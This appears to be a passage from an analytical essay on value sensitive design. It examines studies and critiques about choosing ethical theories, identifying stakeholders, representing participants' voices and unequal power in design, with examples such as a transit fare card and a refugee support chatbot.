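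In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann tested whether ethical theories help people notice values. They studied 71 master's students in information systems. In one semester, 36 students worked individually, 24 on an imaginary smart teddy bear and 12 on an imaginary app for bike couriers. In the next, 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform. After introductory courses on the three theories, all the students answered three questions. The first asked about consequences for stakeholders, and the second about effects on people's character. The third asked which of their own maxims the technology would foster or harm, considering only maxims fit to be universal laws.

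The participants came up with 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Two coders sorted these into 113 values: 41 instrumental ones (such as ease of use), 25 intrinsic ones (such as equality) and 47 virtues.

| Theory | Ideas | Different values found | Largest group of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values (47.3%) |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | Virtues (66.3%) |
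| Deontology | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

Utilitarianism produced the most ideas, but many were familiar ones such as health, privacy and productivity. Virtue ethics accounted for 44 of the 47 virtues, including courage, which might diminish in a child who always has a digital companion. Deontology prompted ideas about freedom and equality. Across all three theories, only one idea concerned the natural environment, that bike deliveries might make a city greener, and ideas about individuals outnumbered ideas about society by almost five to one.

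Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that designers should combine several theories. The results suggest that people who ask different questions notice different things. But no group worked without a theory, so the study can't show how many of the 113 values the students would have found by thinking about teddy bears without one. The deontological question also came last, when participants had already written down many of their ideas, which may help explain its low total. Nobody had to choose between the values, either. A team that combined theories would have more values to consider and probably more conflicts among them.

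### Does choosing a theory for each project answer Manders-Huits?

Cociancig and Heuer report that the founders didn't adopt a theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". Philosophers are unlikely to settle on one theory soon, and design teams can't wait for them. In their 2019 book, Friedman and colleagues say that the approach can instead serve many theories. Their examples include van Wynsberghe's care robots and a missile system whose user interface Cummings designed using just war theory, the study of when and how people may fight wars.

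The founders' position is reasonable for a general method, and their critics end up close to it. Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend a mid-level ethical theory but leave designers free to choose their own. They differ from the founders mainly in thinking that a design team ought to have a theory.

Designers who are free to choose an ethical theory can meet the first half of Manders-Huits's demand by saying which one they chose. The second half is harder to meet. Logging journeys could be acceptable under one theory and not under another, so the transit authority now has to justify its choice of theory, and Value Sensitive Design gives it no more help with that than with the original conflict. The choice can matter a great deal. Just war theory may help designers give the missile system a better interface, but a pacifist would have objected to the missile itself.

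Adopting an official theory wouldn't have removed the problem, because the founders would then have had to justify their choice to every designer who disagreed with it. An official commitment to Kant would go some way towards satisfying philosophers such as Manders-Huits, who want the approach to have more normative content. But it would also confirm the fears of Le Dantec and his colleagues, and of Borning himself, who want it to impose less on people whose values differ.

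The more practical danger is that a team will pick its theory after seeing which one favours the design it already wanted. A transit authority that hopes to log journeys will find welfare-maximising attractive once it learns that the 20 objectors don't mind very much. As a partial safeguard, Jacobs and Huldtgren suggest stating the principles at the start and sticking to them. Teams could also report what they would have built under a rival theory. This would show whether the choice of theory makes much difference to the design and, if it does, which principle the people on the losing side need to argue with.

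## Who speaks for stakeholders, and what if their power is unequal?

People who lose out in a design decision can contest it only if someone consults them. When critics object to how value sensitive design handles participation, they may mean that designers counted the wrong people as stakeholders, that the published account left out what stakeholders said, or that stakeholders had no way to change the design. Critics often conflate these complaints, but a project can avoid one problem and still have another. A transit authority might count homeless riders among the stakeholders of its new fare card and quote them at length in its report, but still build the card as originally planned.

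### Who counts as a stakeholder?

Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design has no clear method for identifying stakeholders. The 2006 chapter calls for designers to identify them systematically but doesn't explain how. The later steps depend on the list of stakeholders, so a team that forgets a group won't interview its members and probably won't notice when the design works against them.

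Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, reviewed the published projects and found the same gap. The UrbanSim team, for example, counted urban modellers and technical planners as direct stakeholders, and residents of the region and its neighbours as indirect ones. Researchers working on phone apps for keeping teenagers safe counted teenagers and their parents as direct stakeholders, and the teenagers' friends and the friends' parents as indirect ones. Both lists are sensible, but neither team explained how it chose its stakeholders, so readers can't tell whom it overlooked.

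Yetim's remedy is discourse ethics, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open argument. Designers can't conduct this argument alone on other people's behalf, so they have to find out who is affected. To help them do so, Yetim borrows twelve questions from the systems theorist Werner Ulrich about whom a project serves, who controls it, whose expertise counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. Participants answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. If the card's manufacturer decides which data to log, but participants think riders ought to have a say, they have identified an arrangement to challenge.

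To identify the stakeholders themselves, Yetim adapts a procedure with four steps:

1. The participants define the project and its limits.
2. Each of them writes down, alone, every party that might be involved.
3. As a group, they add parties who can, will or ought to fill particular roles, such as client, decision-maker, expert or witness for those who are absent. A moderator asks questions to widen the list.
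4. They decide which parties to involve, and in which phases of the project.

The stakeholders then have up to three kinds of discussion. Pragmatic discussions are about the best way to reach an agreed goal, and ethical ones are about which values a group wants to live by. Moral discussions are about which rule would be fair to everyone when values conflict, and their results take priority. If riders and the transit authority disagree about logging, they can debate which value should guide them, ask whether everyone would accept different cards for different riders, or look for a single rule they can all accept.

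Yetim tries this out on paper by revisiting the cookie project. People from different cultures could argue about what counts as adequate disclosure, and whether it would be fair to give different communities different versions of the cookie tool. A discussion feature inside the browser would let users go on objecting after its release. But the list of people affected soon becomes unmanageable. It includes researchers, funders, the browser's users in every country and their governments, and perhaps indirectly all of humanity. Since they can't all take part, Yetim allows that researchers may have to act as witnesses for the rest by reading, drawing on experience or imagining the effects, which is not very different from what designers were already doing.

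The procedure also needs participants before it has identified any, so whoever chooses the people for the second step has considerable influence over the list they produce. Yetim claims only that the questions make people's judgements about boundaries explicit, not that they can separate right boundaries from wrong ones. This is still useful, because an excluded group can contest a written list with reasons. Yetim suggests that a half-day workshop may be enough for a limited set of participants.

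In their 2019 book, Friedman and colleagues concede that there is "no guaranteed way" to find every stakeholder, but they offer some prompts. They advise designers to think of stakeholders as roles rather than as particular people. One common role is the "human data point", someone whose details are held in a system they can't access. They also ask designers to consider groups outside the mainstream, such as victims of domestic violence and people who don't use the technology.

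These prompts should help a team find people it would otherwise miss. They are less helpful for seeing who can overrule whom, because a role describes a person's relationship to the technology rather than to other stakeholders. For example, a hospital director and a junior nurse may both be direct stakeholders in the same records system.

Friedman and colleagues point readers to Deibel, who explored what counts as a good reason for designers to disregard a group's views. Value Sensitive Design's *Publications* page lists the work as a 2011 doctoral dissertation on how adults with reading disabilities adopt assistive technologies. The question could arise there if, for example, some lecturers regarded software that reads text aloud as cheating. Designers would need to know this, because it might discourage students from using the software, but they wouldn't have to give lecturers a button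 that turns it off.

It seems fair to set a view aside if it rests on a mistake about reading disabilities, or if acting on it would deny other people something they are owed. It isn't fair to do so because a group is small or expensive to consult. Designers can also reject a view and still consult the people who hold it. For example, the lecturers may be wrong about cheating but still know a lot about what happens in an exam hall.

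### Whose words reach the reader?

In two of their four proposals from 2012, Borning and Muller called for papers to give participants a stronger voice and to make the researchers' own voice clearer.

If a paper on the fare card reports that riders valued privacy and supports this with one sentence from an unnamed rider, readers can't tell whether she cared more about the ticket price, or whether she would agree with the researchers' interpretation of her remark. More quotations would only partly help, since the researchers would still choose them. Borning and Muller cite a guide to collaborative ethnography, a kind of fieldwork in which the people studied help shape the written account and can say when the researchers have misunderstood them.

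The worry about researchers is that they write in a disembodied voice, as if the text came from nobody in particular. Readers may then mistake the judgements of a few people, with their own backgrounds and interests, for facts. Borning and Muller's references include studies of eugenic sterilization and of racial purity laws in the United States and Nazi Germany, as well as *The Bell Curve*, Herrnstein and Murray's 1994 book on intelligence and class. When a scientist uses an impersonal voice to classify people as unfit, readers find it harder to ask who made that judgement and why.

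These are extreme comparisons for research on browser cookies, and the impersonal voice was only part of the trouble, since many eugenicists were open about who they were and what they wanted. But a milder form of the problem arises in value sensitive design. According to Friedman and colleagues, individual UrbanSim designers tended to favour environmental sustainability, while some interest groups wanted economic development. A reader who knows this can check whether the software gives business growth as much attention as farmland. The team drew up principles and a scheme for setting priorities, partly to limit the influence of these preferences.

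Researchers have since adopted a "researcher stance" section, in which they state the values and background they bring to a project. In *The future of value sensitive design* (2020), Friedman, Hendry and colleagues call this a best practice and add that researchers disclose their relationship to the participants. They say that the field has carried out many of Borning and Muller's proposals. The 2019 book is more cautious, saying that the section "goes some distance" towards representing designers' points of view.

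The cautious version is more accurate. A researcher stance section addresses the proposal about researchers but not the one about participants. Researchers also decide which of their own values are relevant enough to mention, and they may not know how those values affected their findings. If a researcher discloses being a middle-class engineer who cares about privacy, readers have a reason to be alert, but they still can't see what a homeless rider would have written. The disclosure also doesn't oblige the researcher to do anything differently.

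### Who can change the design?

Participatory design developed in Scandinavia alongside strong unions and co-determination laws, which gave workers a say in how their employers ran the workplace. Workers who disliked a proposed system had a union to support them and some legal means of objecting. Value sensitive design borrowed the idea of involving people but couldn't reproduce those institutions, least of all in homes, shops and public squares. People who walk past a camera, for example, have no union to negotiate for them as typesetters do.

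In the plaza study, for example, the researchers recognised passers-by as indirect stakeholders and took care to ask what they thought, but the camera was already running. The objectors' answers informed conclusions about future designs, but the method gave objectors no veto over the current one. Photo elicitation can let participants steer an interview, but it gives them no more control over the product.

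Miller and colleagues' code-sharing project came closer to giving people a veto. Yetim reports that the team treated recording who searched for what as a value dam because at least 11% of respondents strongly agreed that it compromised their privacy. In the plaza survey, 22% called the display a violation of their privacy. The questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a threshold near 11% would probably have ruled out the camera.

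This gives a minority real influence. But Yetim asks who sets the threshold, and here the researchers set it. Had they chosen 15%, 11% would not have been enough to stop the logging. Respondents also answered separately, so they could not persuade one another or propose a different feature. Participation went no further because the organisation's management didn't value participatory design for the project. Yetim admits that his questions would be less practical in a case like that.

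Designers don't have all the power, so sharing theirs with stakeholders may not be enough. A manager may overrule a designer who agrees with every stakeholder. *Ethics and Values in Design* examined 18 approaches to bringing ethics into design and found none that treated designers as having little freedom to act. It rated the freedom assumed by value sensitive design as high, because that approach presupposes that designers can identify the relevant values, give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and build all this into the product. It rated design justice as moderate. Design justice is concerned with how design distributes harms and benefits among groups, and its proponents see designers as part of a wider system of domination.

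Borning, Nathan and three other researchers discussed power at the Leiden workshop. Friedman and colleagues' grand challenges paper admits that projects had, with a few exceptions, "not directly addressed the issue of power". The admission carries weight because it comes from one of the founders of value sensitive design. Many teams had assumed that their own practices, an organisation's policies or the law would lead them to do the right thing.

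They also call for methods that distinguish power "to" from power "over". They don't define the terms, but the fare card illustrates the difference. A card that works on every bus gives riders the power to get around, while a log of their journeys and the ability to cancel a card remotely give the authority power over them. A team that considers only benefits and harms might record the card's usefulness as a benefit but overlook riders' dependence on the authority's good behaviour, since the authority may never misuse the log.

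Researchers also have power over stakeholders. Borning and colleagues point out that researchers decide whom to hear, in what order and how, and what counts as data. The paper recommends giving people ways to respond during the research, and acknowledging when forces outside the team make a change impossible. Both recommendations seem sensible, and the second would have been particularly useful to survey respondents who believed that management would listen.

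Software makes the imbalance worse in some ways. In the same paper, Jason Millar and Dave Miller write that small groups who design intelligent algorithms can affect very large numbers of people, and can change a system quickly by updating it. Borning and colleagues add that when programs run on a provider's servers, users see only the surface. A provider can get people's agreement to one version and replace it the next month, which weakens any consultation that ends at launch. This is the best argument for Yetim's idea of letting users challenge a design while they use it.

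Millar and Miller also suggest that it might be best to analyse such algorithms as stakeholders in their own right. That could make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because a company could present its own choices as the interests of its algorithm.

In *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, Pozzi and De Proost (2024) describe how little say affected people can have. In 2016 the start-up X2AI launched Karim, a chatbot offering psychological support to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. In the United States, a version of the chatbot supplemented human therapy, but the refugees used Karim without professional supervision. The pilot involved 60 Syrians, mostly men and boys, in a country with over a million Syrian refugees. When the chatbot handled Arabic dialects poorly, the developers hired Syrians to correct the language. This improved the wording, but Pozzi and De Proost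 argue that the chatbot still imposed Western ideas of how therapy should work.

Pozzi and De Proost call the resulting harm participatory injustice, which means wrongly excluding people from producing knowledge. Their example is a teacher who answers a student's requests for information but ignores a question meant as a contribution to the discussion. The same can happen in design research if a team welcomes people's answers but never lets them dispute the questions. As a first step, they propose that designers use capability sensitive design and treat this kind of participation as a capability to protect. Their argument is conceptual, and they haven't shown that this approach would produce a better chatbot. The approach also leaves designers responsible for protecting refugees' participation.

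The founders of value sensitive design consider the problem unsolved. Friedman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that treating indirect stakeholders as legitimate helps people in weaker positions "to some extent", but that how best to account for power "remains an open question". They asked what they could adapt from participatory design. Young, Magassa and Friedman also published a method in 2019 for bringing underrepresented voices into technology policy documents. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* proposes designing assistive technologies with older adults, and finds that value sensitive design fits well with this kind of co-design. Its main criticism, however, is the familiar one about telling defensible values from preferences, rather than about unequal power.

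Co-design involves people earlier, but they still need some assurance that their views will affect the design. Before the work starts, a sponsor could promise to remove any feature that a certain share of participants strongly oppose, and let participants help set that share. It could also publish its reasons whenever it overrules them. Many sponsors would refuse, but participants would then know, before giving up their time, that they were only being asked for advice.
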